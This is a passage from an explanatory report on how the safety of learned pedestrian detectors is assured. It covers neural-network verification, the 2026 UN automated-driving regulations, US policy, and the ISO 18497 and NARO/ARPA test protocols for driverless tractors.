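for every image x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, the network gives the same correct answer.

If ε limits the change in each pixel, this covers every combination of small changes in brightness, far more than anyone could test. For an object detector, the property is more complicated because the output includes boxes and confidence scores. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of object detection in sonar images, specifies that noise of size ε must not lower the confidence in an object below the detection threshold or change the object's class.

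Such proofs take a lot of computation, because verifying a neural network is an NP-complete problem and the work can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. *ROSAR* describes verification as infeasible in most cases for detectors of realistic size, and *LipSSD* (2026) finds that formal verification does not yet apply to large detection models and datasets.

An annual competition compares verification tools on speed and on how well they scale to larger problems. The organisers run every tool themselves on standard hardware, which keeps the comparison fair (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

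Even with faster tools, proofs of local robustness would not show that a network detects every pedestrian. A proof about one picture of a standing worker covers slightly brighter and darker versions of that picture. If the worker crouches or steps to the left, thousands of pixels change by large amounts, and the proof does not cover the new picture. The AMLAS guidance similarly notes that knowing a network tolerates pixel changes of less than 0.06 is little help in predicting how it will perform in rain. A robust network can also be consistently wrong, missing the crouching worker in every slightly altered version of an image.

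To prove that the detector recognizes pedestrians correctly, an engineer would need a mathematical definition of which images contain a pedestrian, and nobody can write one.

Formal verification is more useful when the inputs are a few physical quantities. The AMLAS guidance cites a neural network that advises drones how to steer to avoid collisions. Researchers proved that it gives no inconsistent alerts in certain regions of its input space. The battery gauge in the previous section would be a better candidate for such a proof than any camera-based system, because its inputs are voltage, current and temperature.

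## The 2026 UN rules for driverless vehicles

On June 24, 2026, WP.29, the UN forum in which governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves. With them, the UN has begun to make the safety case a legal requirement. SMIRK's developers wrote and published theirs voluntarily. A carmaker that follows ISO/PAS 8800 also writes one by choice, but usually nobody outside the company reads it.

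Both rules apply to an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task under stated operating conditions. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal guide to the drafts, explains that this includes robotaxis and Level 3 systems like BMW's, which can prompt the driver to take over. Separate rules still cover driver assistance such as lane keeping.

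### Two treaties, one set of requirements

The two documents have a shared technical foundation but belong to different treaties, which give them different legal force.

| | UN Regulation 185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Main users | EU, Japan, South Korea and others that use type approval | A broader group that includes the United States, China and Canada |
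| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals | A template that each country may write into its own law |
| Takes effect | Around January 30, 2027, unless too many countries object | Established by the vote in June 2026, but manufacturers have duties only under national rules |
| Who reviews the safety case | The type-approval authority | An assessor that the country designates |

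Type approval means that an authority certifies a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it.

Press reports disagreed about when the rules would take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that they were expected to enter into force in roughly a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The United Nations' (2026) formal notice of July 30 supports the later date for Regulation 185. The notice gives the parties to the 1958 Agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force the same day. Individual countries can still opt out.

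GTR 26 has no comparable date. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US regulator NHTSA, explains that after the vote each party should start its national process for adopting all or part of the text, and give its reasons in writing if it finds that it cannot.

Neither document covers driverless tractors. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles as the categories in Regulation 185. Agricultural tractors are in a separate category, T, which is not listed.

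### What a manufacturer has to do

A manufacturer first needs a safety management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to manage safety over the whole life of the ADS. An auditor checks the safety management system. This requirement is meant to prevent failures like Uber's, whose inadequate risk assessment contributed to the death in Tempe.

The depth of the audit will depend partly on a guidance document that is still in draft. Under the draft, companies were expected to actively develop their staff's competence through structured training. A July 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would shift the focus to whether training plans exist and the company maintains them. Another proposal would remove the word "effective" from a passage about communication channels. Auditors can check that a plan exists much more easily than they can check that it works,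 but a plan improves safety only if it works.

The safety case comes next and must show that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk. It must cover normal driving, critical situations and failures, and show how the car reaches a safe state when it can no longer continue. According to Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, the draft required the car, among other things, to obey traffic rules, respond properly to priority vehicles and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably.

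These requirements are sensible, but they can conflict. The Waymo cars drove past school buses to get out of a priority vehicle's way, and the Cruise car dragged a woman while moving to clear a traffic lane. A useful safety case therefore has to show which requirement prevails when they conflict. The group drafting the guidance has postponed one such question, which is how to treat a car that stops where its position contributes to a collision.

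The manufacturer must support the case with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Its test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria. One way to check a simulator is to repeat some of its scenarios on a track and compare the results. The credibility requirement is important because SMIRK's team had found that similar scenarios could produce quite different results in two simulators.

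The rules don't prescribe a fixed set of tests. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Authorities audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios and can run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's results.

Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports describes three kinds of report in the draft rules: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant events and periodic reports on wider trends. Near misses are important to this monitoring because they are much more common than crashes.

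The European Commission has tested whether simple measurements can identify dangerous moments, using a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front did best, scoring 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving, where guessing would score 0.5. This means the measurement has about an 88% chance of ranking a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving.

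Such indicators can miss errors made by learned detectors. If the car calculates its near misses from its own perception, a pedestrian the detector overlooks doesn't appear in the figures unless the car hits that person or another source reveals the mistake.

Finally, each vehicle needs a data storage system that records safety-relevant information for later oversight. These records would make it easier to check a company's account of a crash. They would have been useful after the Cruise collision, when the first reports left out the dragging.

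### The competent and careful driver

The rules require the ADS to be safe "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

A competent and careful driver should be a higher standard than the average driver, but it is harder to measure because nobody records how many miles such people drive. Proving that a vehicle meets it also takes longer. If careful drivers had half as many serious-injury crashes per mile as the average driver in Waymo's cities (an invented figure), the crash-free miles that a new release needs would rise from 14 million to about 29 million.

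The July proposal for the guidance lets manufacturers choose how to apply the test, as long as they explain their choice and account for national differences. They can compare the ADS with a reference driver, perhaps using crash data from a suitable group of people. They can also define how a careful driver would behave in a given situation. For the child hit near the school in Santa Monica, a manufacturer using this second approach would determine how fast a careful driver would have passed a double-parked SUV at drop-off time. The proposal does not rank the approaches, and manufacturers can combine them.

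This freedom is reasonable because the two approaches catch different problems, but it also lets a manufacturer pick the comparison that makes its results look better. For example, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco was 35% or 90%, depending on the analysis.

The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales faced this difficulty earlier, when they consulted on three possible safety standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Some respondents said all three were too low, and others stressed that any standard must be measurable.

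### What the rules ask of a learned component

Published summaries of the two regulations and the draft guidance list no duties specific to machine learning or training data. A manufacturer with a camera-based detector must show that the car avoids people. That evidence would cover how it collected the training pictures, and whether they include enough people in work clothes, only if the manufacturer or the assessor raised those questions. ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary but much more specific about data.

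The draft GTR did contain a statement on the use of AI. Carmakers' and suppliers' associations proposed clarifying it in December 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). The guidance cannot fill the gap by itself, because it explains the regulations without adding obligations. It will probably also be late. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect.

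WP.29 is dealing with AI separately and slowly. In early 2024, its working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, downgraded a draft resolution on AI to a "guidance document" because the text was not mature enough. In June 2025, WP.29 adopted terms of reference for an informal working group on AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence in vehicles* (2025) records a proposal before GRVA that September for guidance on assessing the datasets used in automated driving. This guidance, which has not yet been adopted, would address the part of the detector's safety case that the current rules leave most open.

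In October 2026, the Netherlands made a different suggestion to the AI group. Manufacturers would run an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring in operation. Authorities would check these processes, and would not need special tests for AI products or a new approval for each updated model. This would suit companies that update their software every few weeks. However, a software update caused Waymo's cars to drive past school buses. If no one outside the company examines an update before its release, finding such a fault depends on the company's own tests covering the behaviour that changed.

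Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Such systems can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but they are hard to inspect, their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. They may also have no separate pedestrian detector that can be tested by itself to provide evidence for a safety case. Japan proposes to identify the issues first, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

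A new drafting group will take up these questions in a second phase of work, starting with a meeting in The Hague on December 7, 2026. It expects at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. Its work list includes end-to-end AI, software updates and remote support. A British paper distinguishes remote workers who give the car information from those who drive it, and suggests possible rules for what the car should do when expected help doesn't come. The Austin incident points to another case, in which help comes promptly but is wrong.

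### Can an authority judge the argument?

The new rules leave the design and much of the proof of safety to the manufacturer, which is the main reason supporters like them and also why others distrust them. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), praises their "technology neutral" approach and expects them to prevent the fragmented national rules that had caused developers extra work. The AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor-vehicle administrators, also prefers performance requirements to prescriptive ones.

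The case for neutrality is good, and much the same as ISO's case for setting no general error limit in ISO/PAS 8800. Fixed tests can also leave out what matters most. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, since 2022. The ETSC, a European road-safety organisation, complained that the regulation's draft tests focused on other vehicles and covered pedestrians and cyclists in cities too little.

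But the ETSC could make this complaint only because the list of tests was public. If each manufacturer chooses its own tests and keeps its safety case confidential, only the authority that reads the safety case can notice that pedestrians are missing from it.

Consumer Reports doubts that this will be enough. It considers the comparison with a human driver sound as a general idea, but says that manufacturers cannot certify compliance, and regulators cannot check it, without objective criteria. It also warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case may become a paperwork exercise.

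Careful reviewers can still miss a lot in a safety case. People from several organisations reviewed SMIRK's, which is far smaller than any real car's, yet the published version still contains the changed limit and omits the high miss rate for the construction worker. To catch such problems, an authority would need the raw test results and people who can analyse them.

Regulation 185 includes a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities. During drafting, Switzerland asked whether it also applied to authorities that receive approvals from abroad, and the United Kingdom replied that it applied only to those that grant them. Countries recognise each other's approvals, so one authority's decision can give a vehicle access to many markets, and a weak review by any authority would affect all of them.

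According to a British paper from September 2026, some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions match no requirement. The paper raised the options of aligning the assessment section with the requirements, simplifying it or dropping it.

China intends to combine the two approaches. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (Wang, 2026) reports that the country's planned mandatory standard builds on the same mix of audits and tests but adds standardised test scenarios. These would give every authority a minimum that it could check without following the manufacturer's whole argument. Passing them would not prove that a car is safe, because manufacturers can tune a system to tests they know in advance.

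### What belongs in a safety case for a whole vehicle

AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case, takes the requirements for the vehicle as given. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, addresses the level above. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes it as calling for a case, built from claims, that covers the vehicle, its infrastructure and the processes around it. Applied to the incidents and tests described so far, its topics might lead to questions like these:

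| Topic | A question for the safety case |
|---|---|
| Autonomy functions | Does the car keep track of a person whose label keeps changing? |
| Verification and validation | How often does the detector miss people in unusual clothing? |
| Tool qualification | Could an error in the simulator hide an error in the car? |
| Dependability | What does the car do when a camera fails? |
| Infrastructure | Can a remote assistant see enough to answer the car correctly? |
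| Safety culture | Can an engineer with a safety concern stop a release? |

Only the second question concerns the detector alone. The Tempe car had detected the woman in time, so a perfect answer to that question would not have been enough to prevent the crash. UL 4600 gives an assessor something to check a safety case against, which the UN rules' general terms do not. But it doesn't set pass marks for driving, so it can't be used to decide how many missed pedestrians are too many.

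### The American approach

The United States supported GTR 26 but has no federal safety rule for automated driving in force. Under its self-certification system, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA enforces the standards and investigates defects afterwards. These standards mostly concern the vehicle's equipment, so a robotaxi with conventional controls can meet them even if its software is bad at detecting people.

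The Transportation Department, which includes NHTSA, announced its strategy for automated vehicles in April 2025. The strategy aims to prioritise the safety of vehicles already operating, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and enable commercial deployment. Balk (2026), in *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities*, describes NHTSA's work on both vehicle design and the ADS that controls the vehicle.

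Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA published 14 final rules on June 3, 2026, removing obsolete text from its vehicle regulations on matters such as roof strength and steering columns. Commenters have also asked the agency to revise its requirements for manual controls, which make little sense in a car without a human driver.

Work on how the ADS should behave is at an earlier stage. In July, NHTSA began collecting comments for an update of its voluntary guidance, and it will accept them until July 31, 2027. The update may include chapters on behavioural competencies, safety cases, remote assistance and what a car should do after a crash. In Congress, a House discussion draft of the *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) would add a section on safety standards for automated driving to federal law.

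In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 79% supported a "vision test" to show that automated vehicles detect people, vehicles and objects as well as a human would. Neither the American system nor the UN rules include a standard test of this kind.

Until that changes, outsiders mostly have to rely on what American companies choose to disclose. Kodiak, a developer of driverless trucks, has described the safety case for one of its trucks as "93% complete". The figure may help track a project, but its meaning depends on what the company counts.

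Suppose a truck's safety case contains 200 claims and the developers have finished the evidence for 186 of them, or 93%. If the other 14 concern the format of maintenance records, the truck may be nearly ready. But if one of them is that the truck stops for a person on the hard shoulder at night, the main claim is still unsupported, because it depends on every claim below it. The unfinished claims are also likely to be among the hardest, since developers tend to finish the easy ones first.

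The percentage can fall when the safety case improves. If a reviewer finds a hazard that nobody had considered, and the developers add 20 claims to deal with it, the case drops from 93% to about 85% complete, although the company now knows more about its truck. To judge the figure, an outsider would need the list of open claims and the name of whoever decides that a claim is closed.

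## Driverless tractors: testing whether a machine detects people in a field

The UN's rules for automated driving don't apply to tractors, and ISO/PAS 8800 was not written for them. Makers of driverless farm machines rely mainly on two series of voluntary standards. ISO 25119 deals with faults in a machine's safety-related electronics and software, and ISO 18497 deals with machines that do some or all of their work without an operator.

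For more than a decade, start-ups, smaller firms and research projects built most driverless farm machines. *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (Happich, Grever and Schöning, 2025) describes a drastic change of strategy among the large manufacturers over the previous two years. CLAAS has partnered with AgXeed and Amazone, and Lemken with Krone, to develop autonomous field work. Because these machines have no driver to watch for people, their sensors and software have to detect anyone in the field.

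### How a field differs from a road

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025), from CLAAS and two German universities, lists three basic differences between farm machines and cars: their size, the work they do and their speed.

A trailed sprayer can be more than 48 metres wide, so its boom can hit a person standing 24 metres to the side of the tractor's centre line. If a forward camera covers 30 degrees on each side, this person leaves its view while still 42 metres ahead. At 10 km/h, the boom then takes at least 15 seconds to reach them. The machine therefore needs sensors along the boom, or software that stores where the person was.

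A harvester also changes its surroundings by cutting a tall crop to stubble and raising dust, so the detector's conditions depend partly on what the machine is doing. Happich and colleagues note that light tillage usually takes place in low vegetation, and harvesting in a standing crop. Dry fields produce dust, and wet ones produce mud, droplets and fog.

Farm machines typically work at up to 20 km/h, so they need less distance to stop than faster-moving cars. With a reaction time of half a second and moderate braking (3 m/s², an assumed figure), a tractor at that speed stops in about 8 metres. A car at 70 km/h would need 73 metres under the same assumptions.

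In standing maize, a crouching worker may be invisible from 8 metres away. Felske and colleagues note that many people consider harvesting the hardest process to automate, mainly because there may be people ahead whom the machine cannot directly see. If leaves hide a person from every sensor, training the network better won't help it detect them. The maker instead has to slow the machine down, choose a sensor that penetrates the crop, or keep people out.

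Keeping people out is difficult too. KAN (2025), a German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, points out that the public can generally enter the danger zones around these machines. It wants the machines to detect children and people with impaired ability as well as workers, and to do so "sufficiently reliably", but someone still has to set a numerical threshold for that.

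### ISO 25119 and the limits of a safety grade

ISO 25119 has four parts, which cover a control system's general principles, initial concept, development, and production and later modification. Its grades, called agricultural performance levels (AgPL), run from a to e, with e the strictest. As in ISO 26262, the grade depends on severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm. A slow tractor is easier to avoid than a car, but a person asleep in the grass can't move out of the way of either.

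Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft (2016), in *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures*, tried to work out what such a grade means for a field robot's cameras. They took the required level from a standard for personal care robots, which requires the top level, e, for avoiding hazardous collisions. Every part of the chain from sensor to brake must reach that level, so the vision system would have to as well. Under the standard, if sensors are unable to reach it, developers must reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

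They proposed assessing whether the vision system is working separately from how well it detects people. They hypothesised that the safety level applies only to whether the system is working. The detection algorithm would be acceptable if its developers followed good coding rules and it met the performance proposed in ISO 18497, which was then still a draft. Simple runtime monitors would check that the camera and software were functioning.

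Ingibergsson and colleagues tried two such monitors on a CLAAS stereo camera. One checked the spread of brightness in the image, requiring at least a tenth of the possible brightness levels to occur, among other things. The other looked for a known landmark, a white square with a black cross, which had to produce more than 900 points in the correct part of the camera's 3D reconstruction. The checks caught a fully covered lens, but both missed a partly covered one. This is a serious gap on a farm, where mud will often cover only part of a lens. They suggested examining how brightness is distributed across the image.

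A monitor that caught every dirty lens would still miss a functional insufficiency, such as a network that fails to detect a crouching worker even though the camera is clean. To address such failures, the proposal relies on ISO 18497 to set a level of detection performance.

### ISO 18497, part by part

In 2024, ISO replaced the single document of 2018 with four parts.

| Part | What it covers | What it leaves to others |
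|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vocabulary and general design principles, such as modes, warnings and start-up | Detailed requirements for each kind of machine |
| 2 | Obstacle protective systems | A binding limit on missed people |
| 3 | Systems that keep the machine inside its operating zone | The zone itself |
| 4 | Verification methods and validation principles | Binding test procedures for each kind of machine |

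In the final draft of Part 1, ISO (2024) defines an obstacle protective system as one that reacts to information from sensors or other parts of the machine to avoid harmful contact with a person or object. Around the machine is a hazard zone, where a person could be injured, and a larger warning zone, where a person might enter the hazard zone if nobody acts. Contact that does no harm can be acceptable, which matters for small, light robots.

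The definition of "automatic" covers functions that "follow defined rules", and a note to the definition allows these to include artificial intelligence. A trained network performs fixed arithmetic, but nobody wrote down the rule by which it recognises a person. The definition therefore allows learned components without addressing why they are hard to check.

Part 2 contains the main requirement for a person detector. ISO (2024) requires designers to provide "prevention of failures to detect, late detection, misclassification and errors in location". Read literally, this means a detector must never miss a person, which no detector can achieve. The same document also states that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions, so the maker must decide how much prevention is enough.

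To help designers, Part 2 lists 18 typical reasons for missed or late detections. Some would affect a car as well, such as low sun and fog. Others are more typical of farm work:

- crops or dust hide the person;
- uneven ground tilts the machine, so that a laser beam points at the soil or the sky;
- a shield or tool blocks the sensor;
- a thermal sensor cannot pick out someone who is at the same temperature as the surroundings.

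A separate list of reasons for misclassification includes a model interpreting real conditions poorly because of its training or validation. The list gives this only as an example of a cause, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a whole life cycle for the data used to develop a model.

Part 2 also has a one-page annex called "Obstacle detection performance", which is informative, meaning that it imposes no requirements. Ingibergsson and colleagues had counted on ISO 18497 to specify how well a detector must perform, but the requirement itself sets no rate.

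Part 3 of ISO (2024) covers systems that keep a machine inside its designated area. Limiting where the machine goes with a fence or a map can make detection easier, but people can still walk into that area.

Part 4, on evidence, lists five verification methods: inspection, measurement, test, simulation and analysis (ISO, 2024). A table gives the minimum methods for each requirement in the other parts. For validation, the maker then evaluates whether the tests and their conditions were appropriate, whether the risk fell as intended and whether the control system reached its performance level. Informative annexes describe test objects and weather and give about 25 pages of example procedures.

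All the parts with design or verification principles exclude detailed requirements for design, verification and validation. ISO intends type-C standards to supply these. A type-C standard covers one machine or group of machines and takes precedence over general standards. One for driverless cultivators could specify the test dummy, the stubble height, the number of runs and how many of them the machine may fail. Where no such standard exists, the maker has to work out the details from its own risk assessment, as ISO explained in its summary of the draft of Part 4.

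ISO's reason is that farm machines and their functions vary too much for one set of requirements. This is convincing, since the same test would hardly suit both a light weeding robot and a 48-metre sprayer. But without common requirements, a manufacturer that follows ISO 18497 still has to decide for itself how often its tractor may fail to detect someone.

The series also excludes forestry and driving on public roads, so it does not apply while a tractor travels between fields by public road.

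### The tests in Japan, France and Britain

Several countries wrote test protocols before there was any internationally recognised certification. Japan's national agricultural research organisation (NARO) developed one for tractors that work without a driver while an operator supervises from in or near the field. This protocol, *Autonomous Agri-machinery Test (tractors)* (2021), uses the standard obstacle from ISO 18497, a round object about 80 cm tall with two sections, 38 cm and 14 cm across. The obstacle represents a seated person, according to Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025) in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*.

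The tractor drives towards the obstacle at its maximum permitted speed, first forwards and then in reverse. Testers place the obstacle on the tractor's centre line and in line with the outer edges of the tractor and its implement. To pass, the tractor must give a warning when the obstacle enters the warning zone, and the tractor and implement must stop without touching the obstacle when it enters the hazard zone.

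The test takes place on a flat, paved surface, so it includes no crops, mud or bumps. NARO has a separate test in a field of at least 50 by 20 metres, but it checks whether the tractor stays inside its zone and operates properly. The protocol doesn't specify how many times to repeat the obstacle test. The applicant chooses the implement, and passing with a narrow cultivator doesn't show that the tractor would detect people in the path of a wide one.

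The French Agricultural Robot Performance Assessment (ARPA) came from the research institute INRAE and French robot makers. It has four protocols:

| Protocol | Test object | Procedure | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA 1 | Standard obstacle | The robot drives towards it in undisturbed conditions, with the obstacle straight ahead and then to the sides | Give an alarm and stop before contact |
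| ARPA 2 | Standard obstacle | The robot stands still in a chamber with artificial fog and then rain; the obstacle is at the edge of the hazard zone, then of the warning zone | Detect the obstacle |
| ARPA 3 | None | The robot follows set paths in an irregular area shaped like a whale, including a path that crosses the edge | Stay inside the area |
| ARPA 4 | Heated child dummy | The dummy stands, lies along the robot's path or lies across it, in a field or between orchard rows | Stop before contact |

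ARPA 4 is the most demanding test for a person detector. Its dummy is small and lies down, which makes it easy to miss. It also has a human shape and gives off heat that a thermal camera can detect. The dummy's design comes from the car industry. ISO 19206-2 (ISO, 2018) specifies the size, shape and sensor response of two pedestrian targets, a walking adult and a running child aged six or seven, but it doesn't set test speeds or pass criteria.

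ARPA 2 begins each weather test with a run without the obstacle. This is sensible because a sensor that reacts to the fog itself would otherwise appear to have detected the obstacle. However, the chamber test uses the standard obstacle, and the child dummy appears only in ARPA 4. The protocols therefore don't show whether the robot would detect a child in fog.

Piovaccari and colleagues give no required detection rate for either country's tests. *Safety* (2025), a procedure from the UK's Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet), tests how well a robot detects, locates and responds to human and non-human obstacles under realistic conditions. It also covers response timing, safe stopping and collision avoidance.

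Before that test, the robot must pass one on recorded data and another with live detection. ARRNet's *HRI* (2025) describes the first, which runs the detector on recorded sequences and measures its precision (the share of reported people who are really there) and recall (the share of people present whom it finds). The test can also count how often the software loses track of someone's identity, a weakness similar to the one that contributed to the crash in Tempe.

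### What a few passes say about a learned detector

Suppose a tester runs the robot once with the dummy in each of ARPA 4's three positions, and the robot stops every time. By the same reasoning as for failure-free mileage, (1 − p)³ = 0.05 gives a failure rate p of 63% per run. Three passes therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 63%.

NARO's hazard-zone test has three obstacle positions in each of two directions. Six runs without a miss, one for each combination, would rule out only failure rates above 39%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that a machine detects people at least 95% of the time, a tester would need 59 runs without a miss.

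A rule that allows some misses is easier to pass. Suppose a procedure required detection in at least 95% of 20 trials (both numbers are invented), so a robot could miss once and still pass. A robot with a true detection rate of only 90% would pass about 39% of the time.

Even a true detection rate of 95% might be far too low. If someone steps into the tractor's path once every hundred hours, as in the earlier farm-hours calculation, missing one person in twenty means one miss every 2,000 hours, a rate 500 times the upper limit for PL d. This comparison overstates the risk, because people often hear a tractor and step aside, and staged tests may be harder than ordinary encounters. However, these two effects would together have to reduce the rate by a factor of 500 to bring it down to the limit.

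Repeating the same run also adds less evidence than the arithmetic implies. With the same pavement, dummy and light, the camera produces nearly identical pictures, and a frozen network gives nearly identical answers. Fifty-nine such runs therefore test the brakes 59 times but amount to only a few tests of the network. More runs with SMIRK's other human figures would not have revealed its trouble with the construction worker.

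The standard obstacle, a round object 80 cm tall, suits a laser scanner or radar that reacts to anything solid, but a network trained to recognise people may ignore it, arguably correctly. SMIRK's out-of-distribution check rejected every geometric shape, so a tractor with that design might fail NARO's test even if it stopped reliably for people.

The tractor's maker could fix this by adding pictures of the obstacle to the training data. The tractor would then pass, but the result would show mainly that it recognises the obstacle. Stopping for anything solid is more cautious and means returning to conventional safety sensors. In a crop, however, the machine may then stop constantly, and ISO lists mistaking passable grass or crops for obstacles as a typical misclassification.

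The tests are a useful minimum for every machine. A tractor that hits a stationary object on dry pavement shouldn't be working in a field, and a moving test checks the sensors, software and brakes together. But the tests can't establish how often a learned detector misses people.

### Why evidence from real fields is slow to collect

A maker could test in the crops where the machine will work, but only while the crops are standing. Krause, Röttgermann and colleagues note in *Field Trials and Evaluation Methods for Sensors used in Perception Systems* (2024) that the seasons limit agricultural experiments, so developers of perception systems have to plan them specially. Their project, AI-TEST-FIELD, built a test environment for evaluating sensors.

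The seasons are an even greater problem for a component that developers keep retraining. If a maker in Germany releases a new version of its detector in November, it can't test that version in standing maize nearby until the next summer, and by then it may have replaced it. Waymo, by contrast, could collect millions of miles on a new release within weeks.

Recorded data offer a partial solution. A maker can film people in maize in August and run every later version of the network on the same recordings, much as ARRNet's first test does. This would show whether a new version had become worse at detecting people, but not how well it works with crops, clothing or dust that the recordings lack. The recordings also become much less useful if the maker changes the camera or its height.

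Weather is also hard to schedule. A chamber like the one in ARPA 2 produces repeatable fog, but real fields combine fog with dew on the lens, low light and wet leaves. Leaving sensors and a humanoid target outdoors for a long period captures such combinations, but testers can't choose which conditions occur or repeat them exactly for a competing product.

Results from one crop are also weak evidence of how a detector will perform in another. It might find nearly everyone on bare soil and perform badly in wheat, so a single detection rate for "the field" would depend mostly on how many pictures came from each. To be useful, results need to include the crop's height, the person's posture, how much of the body was visible and the distance at which the system first detected them. A tractor that needs 8 metres to stop would hit a person it first detected at 6 metres, even though an image test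 would count that detection as a success.

### The industry's own assessment

The strongest criticism of the existing tests comes from the industry. In early 2024, the German machinery association VDMA and the Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF) held a workshop on autonomous farm machinery, where participants examined ISO 18497 and the test cases it had adopted from NARO and ARPA. Happich and colleagues report that the participants found the existing specifications "insufficient for the safe market entry" of autonomous machines.

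The workshop took place some months before ISO published the new edition, but Happich and two colleagues repeated the finding in January 2025, when the edition had been out for half a year. One of the three works for the implement maker Krone, and manufacturers have an interest in standards they can meet, so the finding is hard to dismiss as an unrealistic demand from outsiders.

VDMA responded by setting up a working group on sensor testing, with an emphasis on detecting people. Its members include manufacturers, sensor suppliers, researchers, and specialists in functional safety and machine testing. They want to define test objects that represent people in farm settings and to test complete systems, including the software, instead of sensors alone. The result should be at least an ISO technical specification, which would be voluntary.

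In January 2025, the group was working on two lists. The first covered what testers should measure, how accurate the sensors must be and what the test objects should look like. The second translated crop type, soil and terrain into a few features that affect detection. For the first list, the group was examining standards from other industries. IEC 61496, the established European standard for protective sensors, mostly deals with indoor industrial use, so the group was also drawing on IEC TS 62998, which covers outdoor conditions.

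Members found that the second list becomes harder to standardise as conditions get closer to those of a real field. A later conference paper, which Felske and colleagues cite, proposes testing the single sensor first, then the subsystem, then the whole machine. This would help locate a failure, because a poor result might come from the camera, the network or the way the tractor uses the network's output.

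AEF's own project, which started in April 2024, concerns how autonomous machines from different makers work together. This affects safety because farmers often attach one company's implement to another's tractor. If the tractor's cameras cover a 6-metre path and the farmer attaches a 10-metre cultivator, somebody has to make sure the system protects the outer 2 metres on each side. Happich and colleagues' list of open questions includes how to divide responsibility and liability for such combinations.

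International agreement is further away. Hummel and Hipp (2024), of VDMA, list protocols in France and Japan and codes of practice in Australia and Britain. NARO takes part in work at ISO and the OECD on methods for evaluating robotic farm machinery. This work could eventually spare manufacturers from testing the same tractor differently in each country.

### Describing the field before testing in it

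A tester can only choose representative conditions if the maker has stated where the machine will work. Carmakers do this with an operational design domain (ODD). Felske and colleagues propose an agricultural version, the Ag-ODD, because existing methods don't describe how farm work changes the surroundings.

The description of the domain has four categories: the work process, the scenery, the environment, and dynamic objects such as people and vehicles. The process category records changes, such as a stubble field becoming a cultivated field once the cultivator has passed. Anything the maker doesn't mention is outside the domain, while anything mentioned includes all its varieties unless the description narrows them. Listing "humans" therefore includes children, people lying down and people carrying umbrellas.

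The engineers then write short scenarios and compare them with the description. When a scenario reveals a condition that the machine can't handle, they narrow the domain. When part of the domain has no scenario, they write more. They repeat this until no new scenario requires a change.

One worked example is an imaginary tractor that cultivates stubble fields anywhere in Europe, day and night, as long as there is no rain, snow or hail. The stubble is at most 15 cm tall, and the system must detect people but no other objects. The scenarios then reduce the domain:

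| Scenario | Problem | Change to the domain |
|---|---|---|
| A field in the foothills of the Alps | Steep ground makes safety harder to ensure | Slopes of at most 10% |
| A pedestrian crosses a snow-covered field | The tractor is not designed for snow on the ground | No snow or frozen soil |
| A very tall person stands at the edge, partly hidden by crop residue | The software might classify the person as a tree | No people 2 metres or taller |
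| Dense fog in Denmark | Safe operation is not possible with visibility below 50 metres | Visibility of at least 50 metres |

The engineers also limit the domain to Germany, because collecting data on every environmental condition in Europe would be too complex. They restrict it to one tractor model and one implement.

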